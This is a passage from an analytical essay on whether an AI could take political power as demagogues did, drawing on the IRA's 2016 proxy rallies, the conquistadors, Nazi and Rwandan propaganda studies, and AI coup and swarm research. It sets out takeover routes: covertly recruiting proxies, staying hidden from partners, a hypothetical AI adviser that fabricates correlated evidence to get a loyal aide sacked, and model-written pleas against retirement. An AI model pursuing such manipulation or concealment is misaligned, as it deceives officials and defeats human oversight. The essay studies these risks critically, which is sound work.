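Even if an AI found its followers, they might give it very little power. They would live far apart and follow it for different reasons. Many would be unwell, and psychosis often disrupts thinking and the ability to cope with everyday life. The users Lopez describes mostly produced posts, websites and manifestos. A few of the personas wrote plans to replace present civilization that she calls very silly.

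Their attachment also seems to have been fragile. Lopez reports that many users lost faith, most often after the AI told too blatant a lie, and that the phenomenon cooled noticeably in August 2025, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Users protested, and OpenAI restored the model within days. Lopez credits GPT-4o with inspiring the campaign but does not show that it organized anyone, and many of the protesters may simply have preferred the old product. But the episode shows that one company could cut these users off from their personas overnight. Bavaria banned Hitler from speaking in public for two years in the 1920s, but his party survived, partly because its members still had their local branches and one another.

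Defenders of the AI argument can answer that an AI might want some things that don't require a crowd. Turning scattered recruits into a movement is a separate problem, but one engineer or official with the right access might be more useful to an AI than 10,000 people who write manifestos. Suppose that 500 people in a country hold posts in which each could, acting alone, do something very useful to an AI. If one person in 1,000 is predisposed to follow it, and people in these posts are as likely to be predisposed as anyone else, there is about a 39 percent chance that at least one of the 500 is.

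People with severe delusions tend to lose demanding jobs, or their colleagues notice that something is wrong, so the true chance of finding one in such a post may be lower. A milder attachment to an AI would be easier to overlook, and people who work with AI all day have more opportunity to form one. But the AI would still have to recognize the right person. With the same accuracy as before, it would have about a 33 percent chance of correctly flagging anyone among the 500, and it would wrongly flag about five others. Those five would have sensitive jobs, and many could report the AI to a security department.

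## The view that an AI could use existing organizations or act as one

An AI with scattered followers might be able to use an existing organization instead of building a party out of them. Churches, unions, parties and ministries already have members, money and established ways of getting people to act together. An AI could take an organization's side in a dispute, pay some of its people, or become the adviser its leaders trust most. It could also try to do without most of those people, since thousands of copies of one program can divide up work much as a party's staff does.

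Demagogues also used organizations they had not created. The Nazis grew partly through existing clubs, and both Hitler and Mussolini took office through bargains with established politicians. So a persuader who needs an organization does not have to create it, or even be in charge of it at the start.

### What an organization supplies

Demagogues relied on their organizations for at least six things, and an AI could get some of them much more easily than others:

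| What the organization supplied | How an AI might get it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits | Borrow them from a movement that already has members | They joined for the movement's aims, not the AI's |
| Money | Earn it, steal it or attract donors | Banks and tax offices want to know who owns it |
| Discipline | Supply it through many copies | Copies can follow a plan, but human members may not |
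| Physical presence | Hire people, or borrow an ally's members | Software cannot stand in a street |
| Local trust | Borrow it from people who already have it | Money cannot buy it quickly |
| Access to those in office | Advise officials, or hire lobbyists | Officials can ignore advice |

Copies of one AI model would help most with discipline. A party has to stop its members from quarrelling, defecting and contradicting one another in public, while copies with a shared aim might need little supervision. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated with one another without being told to. But a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the rest, and a company that runs all the copies can switch them all off.

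An AI could hire a few dozen people to gather outside a building, but to raise a street army it would have to find people who believe in a cause. Paying 400,000 men, the size of the SA, $50 each a day would cost $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, and they might leave as soon as the payments stopped. A demagogue's supporters turn up for nothing, and many of them pay dues.

Trust takes longer to acquire than money. An AI could spend years earning the kind of trust that the McMartin parents had in the police, or it could persuade someone who is already trusted to pass on its message.

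### Joining other people's wars

In his 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo criticizes the idea that an AI that starts in a laboratory would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined before it could take power. He offers three counterexamples from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés marched into Mexico in 1519 with about 500 Spaniards, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Inca empire in the 1530s. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513.

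All three men had some weapons better than their enemies', but Kokotajlo thinks the advantage was modest. Many of Cortés's soldiers swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process. A newcomer offers itself as a leader people can agree to follow, defeats one rival, and uses the allies it gains against the next. A force of 500 that doubled after every success would exceed 60,000 after seven successes.

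Cortés's most important allies came from the city-state of Tlaxcala, which had held out against the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards before joining them. According to Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021), an essay by an archaeologist of the region, they contributed tens of thousands of experienced warriors, as well as food, shelter and knowledge of the country. Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021) estimates that Spaniards made up less than 1 percent of the attackers in the final siege.

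These numbers support Kokotajlo's argument by showing how much a small force can achieve with its allies' soldiers, but they also make it less clear that Cortés was the conqueror. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of a book by the historian Matthew Restall, the city fell less to the Spanish than to the leaders of indigenous nations, who had been waiting for a chance to rise against the emperor Montezuma. On that reading, Cortés joined a war between much larger powers, and his allies used him at least as much as he used them.

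Who was using whom depends partly on the date. When the city surrendered in August 1521, Tlaxcala had got rid of its old enemy, and the thousand or so Spaniards present were far from controlling Mexico. Spanish rule spread over the following decades. The empires the Tlaxcalans knew collected tribute and otherwise left their subjects' politics and religion alone, so the Tlaxcalans did not expect the direct rule that Spain imposed. They spent the rest of the century bargaining to keep some self-government. A party that accepted an AI's help might make a similar mistake by assuming that the AI had the same sort of goals as its previous allies.

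Cortés could not rely on his allies either. In late June 1521 the defenders killed more than a dozen Spaniards and captured 68 in a single battle. Tens of thousands of his allies' soldiers then went home. They returned in July, once the defenders were losing again. An AI that depended on existing organizations for supporters could expect them to desert it after a setback.

Many critics of the comparison attribute the conquest to smallpox, which reached central Mexico in 1520. Historians disagree about how bad the epidemic was. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe in the Conquest* (McCaa, 1994) discusses an article in which Francis Brooks calls it a mild attack with little further effect. Other estimates are that between a fifth and a half of the capital's inhabitants died.

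Deaths from disease alone would not have made the two sides equal. If a force faces an enemy 1,000 times its size and disease kills half of them, the enemy is still 500 times its size, and if 90 percent die, 100 times. But an epidemic also kills commanders and officials, and losing its chain of command weakens an army much more than the deaths alone would. Smallpox also struck Cortés's local allies, though the Spaniards suffered far less. Albuquerque had no epidemic to help him, but he was taking ports rather than overthrowing an empire.

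To the extent that disease decided the war, Cortés is another leader who succeeded in a crisis he had not planned. The hatred between Tlaxcala and the Aztecs also began before he was born. His case therefore suggests that an outsider can use an existing organization, but it doesn't show that this is possible without a conflict to join.

Luck is also hard to rule out. Asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that six to a dozen other expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Cortés and Pizarro nearly did the same. Kokotajlo also points out that the Americas had no other empires as large as the two that fell, so the failures were not a series of defeats by comparable states.

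Cortés also had soldiers, horses and guns that could win battles, which made him worth joining. An AI that could only talk would be a less attractive partner. It would need to bring money, information or useful work, and organizations short of staff might welcome all three.

### The rallies of 2016

The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg, has already tried to use American activists without telling them who it was. It ran social media accounts in the names of invented Americans and American groups. It aimed to stir up social conflict in the United States and, during the 2016 election, to help Donald Trump and damage Hillary Clinton. The U.S. Department of Justice identified dozens of rallies that the IRA organized in the United States.

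The department's 2019 report on Russian interference describes the method:

1. An IRA account that already had followers, such as a Facebook group called "Being Patriotic", announced a rally.
2. The people running the account sent large numbers of private messages asking followers to come.
3. They chose one of the Americans who replied to be the coordinator, usually explaining that they were busy that day or lived in another part of the country.
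4. They told journalists about the event and referred them to the coordinator.
5. Afterwards they posted pictures, which made the group look more active to its other followers.

The coordinators were human proxies who did not know whom they were working for. The IRA also paid a Florida woman more than $1,000 to attend two rallies dressed as Clinton in a prison uniform, and it bought signs, flyers and bullhorns. One of its spreadsheets listed over 100 Americans it had recruited for such tasks.

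This did not take many people or much money. The Senate Intelligence Committee reports that the Internet Research Agency (IRA) department working on the United States had over 80 employees by July 2016. They learned on the job, partly from the Americans they contacted. A Texas grassroots group advised one employee, posing as an American, to focus on "purple states", where neither party had a safe majority. In May 2016, according to PBS, the IRA spent $200 on advertisements for two opposing protests outside the same Islamic centre in Houston.

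Turnout varied widely. Videos in Bellingcat's *Florida Trump Flash Mobs Organized by the Russian "Troll Factory"* (2017) show eight Trump supporters on a street corner in Pensacola and eight in Fort Myers. An IRA front called BlackMatters organized a march on Trump Tower in New York for 12 November 2016, four days after the election, and about 16,000 Facebook users said they would go. The Hill's *Thousands attended protest organized by Russians on Facebook* (2017) puts the crowd at as many as 5,000 to 10,000, while BuzzFeed News' *Thousands Of New Yorkers Took To The Streets In An Anti-Trump March* cites an estimate of roughly 5,000.

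The IRA's November march in New York came just after Trump's win, when PBS (2016) reported that protests against him were drawing thousands of people in Los Angeles, Oakland, Chicago, Portland and other cities. Many of the New York marchers would probably have found another march to join, and the IRA had not become hundreds of times better at organizing since August. The structural view predicts that an outsider will get a large crowd when many people are already angry and looking for a protest to join, and only a handful of people otherwise.

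The IRA's attempts to change opinions seem to have achieved less. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady and colleagues, 2023) combined surveys of nearly 1,500 Americans, taken before and after the 2016 election, with records of posts that could have appeared in their Twitter feeds. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to IRA posts. The people who saw the most were strong Republicans, who were already likely to oppose Clinton. People who saw more of the posts did not change their attitudes or their votes measurably more than others did.

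The study covers Twitter, while the IRA organized most of its rallies through Facebook, and a survey of this size could miss a small effect. It is also observational, without the random assignment used in the experiments on AI persuasion. Still, its result is compatible with a crowd of thousands in New York, because someone who organizes a march does not have to change anyone's mind, only to give people who already agree a time and a place. For an AI trying to get people onto the streets, organizing might be a better use of effort than winning arguments.

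### When allies find out

The people who helped the IRA had their own aims. BuzzFeed News' *Black Activists Are Outraged After Reports That They Were Infiltrated By Russia* describes the reaction after the Russian news outlet RBC linked BlackMatters to the IRA in 2017. The activists had been campaigning against racism and police violence and did not want to serve a foreign operation whose other accounts promoted white nationalist causes. Facebook had already shut down the IRA's pages, so the operation lost both its helpers and its audience.

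But the method had worked for nearly two years before it was exposed, including the whole election campaign, since the earliest IRA rally that investigators identified took place in November 2015. This was long enough for an operation meant to influence one election. An AI trying to build a mass movement would need to stay hidden for much longer, and each new partner would add to the risk of exposure. If it worked secretly with ten organizations and each had a 10 percent chance per year of discovering and exposing it, it would have about a 35 percent chance of staying hidden for one year and about a 0.5 percent chance of staying hidden for five.

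An AI could avoid the risk of exposure by being open about what it was, but it would then have to accept its partner's terms. A party that employs an AI can read its messages, limit what it may do, or replace it with a competitor's product. Hitler escaped the control of the conservatives who made him chancellor partly because he had a party and a paramilitary force that did not depend on them. An AI that existed only on its partner's computers would need copies, money or supporters elsewhere before it had that kind of independence.

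### Movements that adopt AI themselves

Organizations may seek out AI before any AI approaches them. Election campaigns already use it, and Kokotajlo has argued that ideological movements in general will adopt AI persuasion to win converts and strengthen existing members' faith. Such a tool would take a worldview as input and look for the words, timing and audience that spread it best. Even a small improvement could matter. If a message reaches 10 percent more new people than a rival at each round of sharing, it will be about 2.6 times as widespread after ten rounds.

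Kokotajlo does not expect the tools to improve suddenly, and he thinks defences against them will improve too. He worries that the largest movements have the most money and data, so they would get the best tools and use them to grow larger. The world might end up with fewer ideologies that are harder to leave.

On this account, an AI would not need to find recruits, raise money or earn local trust, because an existing movement would already have them. But the movement would also choose the message. A church that used AI to deepen its members' faith would be spreading its own religion, and the AI would be powerful only in the way the printing press was during the Reformation. An AI with a different aim would have to change the doctrine gradually enough that nobody objected, but believers often know their doctrines well and argue over small departures.

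The AI's aim would also have to compete for followers. Competing movements benefit from promoting whatever people find most attractive, so an aim that humans find strange or pointless starts at a disadvantage. This gives some protection against an AI that wants something no human would choose, but much less against one whose demands sound like those of an ordinary party, for example that the government should let AI systems run more of the economy.

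### The trusted adviser

An adviser who is nearly always right may not need to be very eloquent. In a hypothetical case, a politician's AI assistant has served her well for a year. When she ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now it suggests that one of her oldest human advisers is secretly working against her. Her chief of staff says the adviser has been away from the office a lot. A think tank publishes charts showing that his past recommendations turned out badly, and voters write to demand the policy he opposes. When she asks the AI for evidence in his favour, it offers only weak arguments.

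The politician does not know that the AI supplied the think tank's analysis and wrote many of the letters. Suppose she first put the chance that her adviser was disloyal at 1 percent, and then saw five pieces of evidence, each three times as likely to appear if he was disloyal as if he was loyal. She should now put the chance at about 71 percent if the five were independent, but at no more than about 3 percent if they all came from one source, because they would then count as a single piece of evidence. She could therefore reason sensibly from what she knows and still sack a loyal man.

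People who worry about this route think an AI could get officials to accept false claims that are only slightly surprising, as its correct advice has often been. They do not claim that it could convince officials of obvious falsehoods. The AI would also summarize the documents and messages that officials read, so they might never see the best objections. Officials who insisted on checking everything would work more slowly than rivals who did not.

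Sceptics reply that democracies have always had advisers with this kind of influence. Scientists exaggerate the threats they study, generals want more weapons, and economists let their politics shape their advice. Ministers sometimes trust them too much and sometimes too little, but the advisers have not ended up ruling the country. On this view, AI advice would cause many bad decisions without giving the AI control. Developers would probably also restrict their models' advice to governments on the most sensitive questions, such as whether AI systems can be trusted.

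The comparison with human advisers becomes less reassuring as people hand more of the work to AI. A human expert advises a few officials on one subject, and they decide for themselves how far to believe the advice. One AI model could advise thousands of officials on every subject, and many of them might also rely on it to judge whether its own advice was sound. If it could influence many appointments, budgets and briefings in the same direction, it would not need to win any single major decision.

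Officials sometimes use AI output without checking it. In 2025 West Midlands Police supported a ban on an Israeli football club's supporters with intelligence that mentioned an earlier match in England that had never taken place. The chief constable later told members of Parliament that Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot had produced the error, and he left his post soon afterwards. The case shows how easily a false claim can enter an official decision. Journalists and a parliamentary committee were still able to trace the error, but nobody had designed it to be hard to find.

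Whether this counts as persuasion is debatable. An official who defers to an AI because it has usually been right is responding to its competence, and she might defer as much to a far less charming system. The AI would also have influence but not authority, in Weber's terms, because the official could stop consulting it and her staff would take orders only from her. If she approved everything it proposed, the difference between influence and authority would become hard to notice.

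### Followers who organize themselves

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, users organized themselves under the hashtag #keep4o to protest, and they soon got the model back. Lai (2026), in *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign. Some users depended on GPT-4o for their work, and others had become attached to it as a companion. Lai found that their separate complaints became a joint protest largely because OpenAI had taken away their choice.

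The users in this case had suffered a real loss, and it was obvious who had caused it. They could already find one another on social networks, and they wrote their own posts and petitions. There is no good evidence that the model directed the campaign, although some users posted text it had written about its own fate. So an AI can benefit from collective action without planning any, provided that people want to keep it and someone threatens to take it away.

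The campaign was less successful later, which is a reason to doubt that an AI could rely on such people. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, though ChatGPT has so many users that this could be several hundred thousand people. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

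Keeping the model available was also the only aim the campaigners shared with it, if a model can have aims. Someone who signs a petition to save a favourite chatbot has not agreed to help it with anything else. A persuader that wanted these users to support all its aims would have to persuade them again for each new one, and it might lose many of them each time.

Attachment to an AI could be more useful in a small group than in a large campaign. A programmer, a publicist and a lawyer who would never have met might each trust the same AI and work together through it. The AI would only have to be a go-between they all believed, not a mastermind. A team of five with the right skills can do a good deal of harm or good, but its size limits what it can do. Its members would also have to be willing to take risks for one another without the friendships that most conspiracies rely on.

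### Copies in place of members

If followers are hard to recruit and keep, an AI could try to imitate them. Schroeder and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*, that one operator could soon run thousands of AI personas with lasting identities and memories. Each persona could join an online community, learn how its members talk, and respond to them individually. The personas could also share what they learned and work towards a common aim while appearing unrelated. Real members of the community might then believe that many ordinary people had independently reached the same opinion.

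The article bases its warning on what current systems can do, and it does not measure how many people such a swarm would persuade. Unlike the IRA, a swarm would not need 80 employees who could pass as Americans online, but it would still have to find readers. The IRA's posts made up only a small part of what most Twitter users saw about the election.

Fake members could give people with an unpopular opinion the impression that many others share it, which private conversations would not do. A thousand convincing accounts saying "I'm going" could bring out a few hundred real people, who would then see that others shared their opinion. If only eight came, as in Pensacola, they would see how few they were. A false impression of strength is therefore most useful where real support exists but is hidden.

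A swarm could replace some of an organization's staff as well as its apparent members. Copies could answer letters, raise money, keep membership records, write speeches in every local dialect and remind volunteers about meetings. McCarthy and Zald thought movements most often lacked the resources for this work. A human leader with such a staff could probably build an organization faster than any demagogue of the 1920s. The volunteers at the meetings and anyone guarding the door would still be human.

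### Labour in place of loyalty

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) take the replacement of people much further in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They argue that anyone who seizes a state has so far needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and the workers who keep essential services running. These people's ability to refuse is one of the main protections against a coup, and AI systems that could do the same work would remove it.

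In March 1920, shortly before Hitler became known, soldiers occupied Berlin and declared the nationalist official Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Most senior civil servants would not carry out his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike stopped the trains and cut off water, gas and electricity. He gave up after four days. If machines that obeyed him had run the ministries, the bank and the power stations, the strike would have achieved much less.

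Davidson and colleagues focus mainly on human leaders. They describe three ways a small group might gain power: by building AI systems that are openly loyal to a head of government or company, by giving systems secret loyalties, or by keeping the most capable systems for themselves. The abilities they consider dangerous include persuasion, weapons development, strategic planning, administration and hacking. An AI acting on its own behalf could benefit from the same changes. If the army and civil service consisted mostly of copies of one model, that model might not need anyone else's cooperation.

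No country is close to that. Governments use AI mostly to write, search and analyse, and people still hold the weapons, drive the supply trucks and repair the power lines. The argument is about what would happen if states replaced those people. They might do so for ordinary reasons, such as to save money or compete militarily. An AI could also encourage them to, and persuading a few officials to automate a department would be much easier than persuading its entire staff to mutiny.

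Power gained in this way would not come mainly from persuasion. Hitler needed people to believe in him because he had no other way to fill the streets, run the branches or collect the money. An AI that could do this work itself would not need an organization of followers, however unpersuasive it was. Anyone who cites demagogues to show what talk can achieve therefore cannot count AI labour as evidence. The distinction also affects what governments should guard against. Limits on how persuasively an AI may speak would do little to stop one that already ran the ministries. Keeping people in posts from which they could refuse an order would protect a country against both a persuasive AI and an obedient one.

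## What the historical studies show about message, crisis and organization

Biographies of demagogues can show that crisis, grievance and organization were present, but not how much each contributed. Economists and political scientists have tried to measure this by comparing towns where Hitler spoke with similar towns where he did not, villages that could receive a radio station with villages where a hill blocked the signal, and elections after banking crises with elections after ordinary recessions. The results are evidence on whether demagogues needed these conditions to have any influence, or whether the conditions only increased it.

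### Hitler's speeches and the Nazi vote

If Hitler rose to power through his speeches, his party should have gained more votes where he spoke. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) tested this from 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban on his public speaking, to March 1933. He made 455 public appearances in that time, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. The party's share of the national vote rose from under 3 percent in 1928 to over 37 percent in July 1932.

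Hitler tended to visit populous areas, and the Nazis generally did worse in cities than in the countryside for other reasons. Simply comparing the places he visited with those he didn't would therefore make his speeches look less effective than they were. To correct for this, Selb and Munzert estimated how likely Hitler was to visit each of about 1,000 counties and boroughs. They used the size of the electorate, the party's previous vote, its estimated local membership, how close it was to winning or losing a seat, the distance to an airfield, whether Hitler had visited before the previous election, and whether Joseph Goebbels, the party's second most important speaker, appeared there in the same campaign. They then paired each visited county with an unvisited one that he had been about equally likely to visit, and compared the change in the Nazi vote. If the vote rose by 16 points in the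 visited county and by 15 in its partner, they would credit the visit with one point.

The study counted a county as visited if its main town lay within ten kilometres of a venue. It excluded places between ten and twenty kilometres from a venue from the comparison group, because people there might have travelled to hear the speaker.

Most of the estimated effects of Hitler's visits were smaller than 1 percent of eligible voters in either direction, and hardly any differed reliably from zero. The estimate was negative for the period from 1930 to July 1932, when the Nazis made their greatest gains. Repeated visits and huge rallies had no more effect than single visits and small rallies. The largest effect in any parliamentary election was on turnout in 1930, which was 2.4 percentage points lower in the places he had visited than the trend in similar unvisited places would suggest. The Communists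 seem to have done worse as a result, but the Nazis did no better than in the unvisited places. Selb and Munzert suspect that Nazi violence around the meetings kept opponents at home. If so, Hitler's eloquence had little to do with the lower turnout.

Hitler's speeches did win votes in the presidential runoff of April 1932, but far too few to change the result. President Hindenburg had won 49.5 percent in the first round to Hitler's 30.1 percent. He did not campaign, and he limited the campaign to six days by emergency decree. Hitler chartered an aeroplane and made 21 appearances in that time. IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't the Deciding Factor in Nazi Party Rise* puts the effect at one to two percentage points in the areas where he held rallies.

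If Hitler's speeches moved few votes, as these findings suggest, his career is weak evidence of the power of speeches and cannot establish a minimum for what a better speaker could achieve. Selb and Munzert attribute Nazi success to mass unemployment, weak support for democracy, voters' detachment from the established parties and weak institutions, but they take these explanations from other research. Their own study compares places that were all going through the same slump, so it cannot show how much the slump contributed.

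The speeches could also have mattered more than the estimates suggest. The comparison measures what a visit added to the Nazis' other campaigning in a county, such as posters and local speakers, not how the party would have done without Hitler. If his reputation won votes equally everywhere, visited and unvisited counties would have gained equally, and the estimated effect would be zero. Selb and Munzert think newspapers and radio did little to spread his message beyond the places he visited, because the public media were mostly hostile and few people read the Nazis' national paper. But people could learn who led the party in other ways.

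Averaging over a whole county also hides how a speech affected the people who heard it. The average county had about 41,000 eligible voters. If 4,100 of them heard Hitler and he won over one in ten, that would be impressive for a single speech, but it would add only 410 votes, or 1 percent of the electorate. An effect that small would be hard to distinguish from zero.

Hitler also wanted more from his speeches than votes. In Kershaw's account, his speaking did much to build the party's membership in Munich when few people outside the city had heard of him. Selb and Munzert found no systematic difference in later party growth between places he had visited and places he had not, but their samples of the membership files were too small to detect changes just after a visit.

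Ordinary party meetings may have won the Nazis more votes than Hitler's speeches did. Selb and Munzert cite research by Dieter Ohr on communities in Hesse where Hitler had not appeared. Between the elections of 1930 and 1931, the Nazis gained more in those communities where the party had held local events. This is consistent with local branches winning votes without an exceptional speaker, though the party may have held its meetings where it already expected to do well.

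### Who controlled the radio

In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena and colleagues (2015) calculated radio signal strength across the country, which depends on distance and terrain, and compared areas with better and worse reception. Before 1933 the government kept the Nazis off the air and broadcast political news favourable to itself, and Nazi support grew more slowly where people could hear it. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the broadcasts favoured the Nazis, and by the election of 5 March the effect of radio had reversed.

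The German economy and most Germans' grievances had hardly changed in those five weeks, but control of radio had. Crisis and grievance alone therefore did not determine which way radio moved voters. But Hitler gained control of radio only after taking office, so it helped him consolidate power and does not explain how he first obtained it.

Adena and colleagues found that, under the dictatorship, Nazi radio led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities and to commit other antisemitic acts. The effect was strongest in places with a history of antisemitism. Where antisemitism had historically been low, the broadcasts reduced such acts and seem to have put people off.

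This result agrees with early research on American elections. According to Selb and Munzert, the refugee scholar Paul Lazarsfeld surveyed voters in Erie County, Ohio, in 1940 because he worried about what he had seen propaganda do for Hitler. He found that the presidential campaign mainly activated voters' existing predispositions. The German radio study also shows that a message can backfire where the predisposition is weak.

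### Hate radio in Rwanda

The Rwandan genocide of 1994 is one of the few cases in which researchers have measured the effect of propaganda on large-scale collective action, which demands more of people than holding an opinion or denouncing a neighbour. A rebel army drawn from the Tutsi minority had invaded the country in 1990. After President Habyarimana's aircraft was shot down in April 1994, extremists from the Hutu majority took over the government and organized the killing of at least 500,000 Tutsis. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station that Hutu extremists had founded the year before, called for the Tutsis' extermination.

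Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used the position of RTLM's transmitters and Rwanda's hills to calculate how much of each village could receive the station. He compared this with the number of people later prosecuted for violence there. About 77,000 faced charges for organized violence, mostly in militias, and 432,000 for violence outside such groups. Participation was 12 to 13 percent higher where coverage was higher by one standard deviation, a typical difference between villages. Reception of another station, which did not incite genocide, made no difference, so it is less likely that villages with good reception were more violent for some unrelated reason.

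Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants, or 10 percent of the total, to RTLM. Of the roughly 22,000 in the militia category, he estimates that 6,000 took part because their own village could hear the station and 16,000 because neighbouring villages could. He found no such spillover among people who acted outside the militias. By these figures, RTLM accounted for roughly 29 percent of participation in militia violence but only about 7 percent of the rest.

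The difference suggests that organization multiplied the effect of the broadcasts. Interviews with perpetrators also suggest this, since they indicate that radio persuaded a limited number of influential people, who then went to nearby villages and recruited others face to face. A persuader with no militia to pass on the message might have reached the same listeners but caused much less violence.

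The broadcasts also made clear to listeners that the government would not punish them for killing Tutsis or taking Tutsi property, and that it wanted them to do so. Listeners had good reason to believe this, since officials spoke on the station and essentially every branch of government was taking part. RTLM's influence therefore cannot be credited to rhetoric alone, because a speaker without a state could not have offered the same protection by using the same words.

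The political scientist Scott Straus is more sceptical about how much RTLM mattered. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, he points out that fewer than a tenth of Rwandans owned a radio, although many more could have listened in groups. A technician testified at the international tribunal for Rwanda that RTLM had two transmitters, which would have left much of the country out of range, yet the genocide took place nationwide.

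Straus also compared the dates when the violence began with four hypothetical maps of RTLM's coverage. He had dates for about two thirds of Rwanda's 145 communes (local districts). In some regions the killing began at once, and in others it began two weeks or more later. None of the maps clearly matched this pattern. The tribunal listed about ten occasions, mostly around the capital, on which RTLM named people or places that were then attacked. Straus argues that even 200 such occasions would have been a small part of the violence. He concludes that radio had a "marginal but real" impact.

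The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If RTLM caused a tenth of participation, or 51,000 people's, about nine in ten perpetrators would have taken part without it, which agrees with Straus's view that radio was not the main cause. Straus examined where and when violence began, while Yanagizawa-Drott examined how many people joined it. Yanagizawa-Drott's calculated coverage is a better basis for estimating the average effect than Straus's hypothetical maps.

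Some steps in his estimate are debatable. A village that could receive RTLM did not necessarily listen to it, and prosecutions are an imperfect count of perpetrators. FIRE, an American free-speech organization, has drawn attention to a later article that questions whether RTLM contributed meaningfully to the genocide. Straus's position has changed little. *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007) describes conditional effects that mattered only in a wider context of violence, and the 2019 version again finds some marginal and conditional effects.

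A better estimate of the average would not show whether that context was necessary. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) makes this point about an earlier draft of Yanagizawa-Drott's paper. He compared villages with better and worse reception, but all were in a country at war whose government was organizing massacres. Finding out what RTLM could have done without those conditions would require observing similar broadcasts in a peaceful country.

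### Far-right votes after financial crises

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) compares the results of more than 800 general elections held in good and bad times in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their vote share by 30 percent on average. This is a relative increase, so a party with 5 percent of the vote would rise to 6.5 percent.

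Neither ordinary recessions nor severe non-financial shocks had a similar effect, so hardship alone does not seem to explain the far right's gains. Funke and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that voters blame financial crises on policy failure and favouritism but see something like an oil shock as nobody's fault at home. If so, a crisis helps a demagogue most when it gives people a grievance against someone they can blame.

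For winning votes, then, a financial crisis is a multiplier rather than a bottleneck, since far-right parties also win votes in normal times. The average effect is small compared with the Nazis' sevenfold rise, from 2.6 to 18.3 percent of the vote, between 1928 and 1930. Either the German crisis was far worse than most, or something else multiplied its effect. The average also supports the sceptics' guess that only a small share of crises would be of much use to an AI waiting to take over a state, since a rise from 5 to 6.5 percent might give a party a few more seats but would not bring down a government.

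These figures describe what followed crises, and crises do not strike countries at random. Voters may already have been about to abandon a government weak enough to let its banks fail. The comparison with other kinds of economic shock reduces this concern but does not remove it.

### Bowling clubs and Nazi recruits

Unemployment was high throughout Germany in the early 1930s, yet the Nazis recruited faster in some towns than in others. In *Bowling for Fascism*, Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017) compared the number of clubs per resident in 229 towns and cities with the rate at which people joined the Nazi party. The clubs ranged from choirs and bowling clubs to groups of animal breeders. Where club density was one standard deviation higher, people joined at least 15 percent faster. Party membership in turn predicted votes for the Nazis.

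Most of these clubs had nothing to do with Nazism when they were founded. A likely explanation for the link is that club members met regularly, so one who joined the party could bring along others who already trusted him. But clubs were not distributed randomly, and towns with more of them may have differed in other ways that made recruitment easier.

The link also depended on political stability. In German states with more stable governments, people in towns with more clubs did not join the party any faster. This is a problem for the substitute rule, because extra organization did not make up for the lack of political instability. The finding fits a bottleneck quite well, and would also fit a multiplier if stability brought the product close to zero.

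An AI would therefore probably find existing organizations more useful in some countries than in others. The stable German states also had unemployed workers and resentment of the Versailles Treaty, but the clubs there did not speed up Nazi recruitment. The study covers one country at one time, so it cannot show how stable a government has to be to keep clubs from speeding up recruitment.

### Agreements with established elites

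Hitler and Mussolini needed help from people already in power to take office, because their votes and members were not enough. In October 1922, as Fascist squads gathered outside Rome, the Italian government asked King Victor Emmanuel III to declare martial law. He refused and invited Mussolini to form a cabinet. Fascists held only 35 of the 535 seats in the lower house, and they had won those seats the year before on lists backed by Giovanni Giolitti, then the liberal prime minister. Hitler had far more votes, but he became chancellor through a similar bargain with conservatives around Hindenburg. The Nazi vote had fallen to 33 percent less than three months earlier, in November 1932.

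An agreement of this kind looks more like a requirement for taking control of a state than something that only makes it easier. Hitler had too few followers to govern alone, and Mussolini's squads might well have lost to the army if the king had signed the decree. Both men had to persuade a small number of powerful people that a partnership was safer than the alternatives. It helped that their followers could make trouble if those people refused.

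### What a multiplier leaves open

The radio studies best fit the view that prejudice and organization multiply the effect of propaganda. Propaganda had more effect where people were already prejudiced and, in Rwanda, where militias could pass it on. The studies don't show that it would have had no effect without prejudice or militias.

Suppose a researcher scores towns for earlier prejudice and finds how many extra denunciations per 100,000 people result from a year of propaganda. Three different rules could all produce a larger effect in more prejudiced towns:

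| Earlier prejudice | Pure multiplier | Multiplier plus a fixed effect | Multiplier with a backlash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The numbers are illustrative. Under the pure multiplier, propaganda has no effect without prejudice. If there is also a fixed effect, propaganda still persuades a few people in a town with no prejudice. With a backlash, it makes such a town less likely to persecute anyone. The German radio results look most like a backlash, although even the least antisemitic towns in Germany probably had some prejudice.

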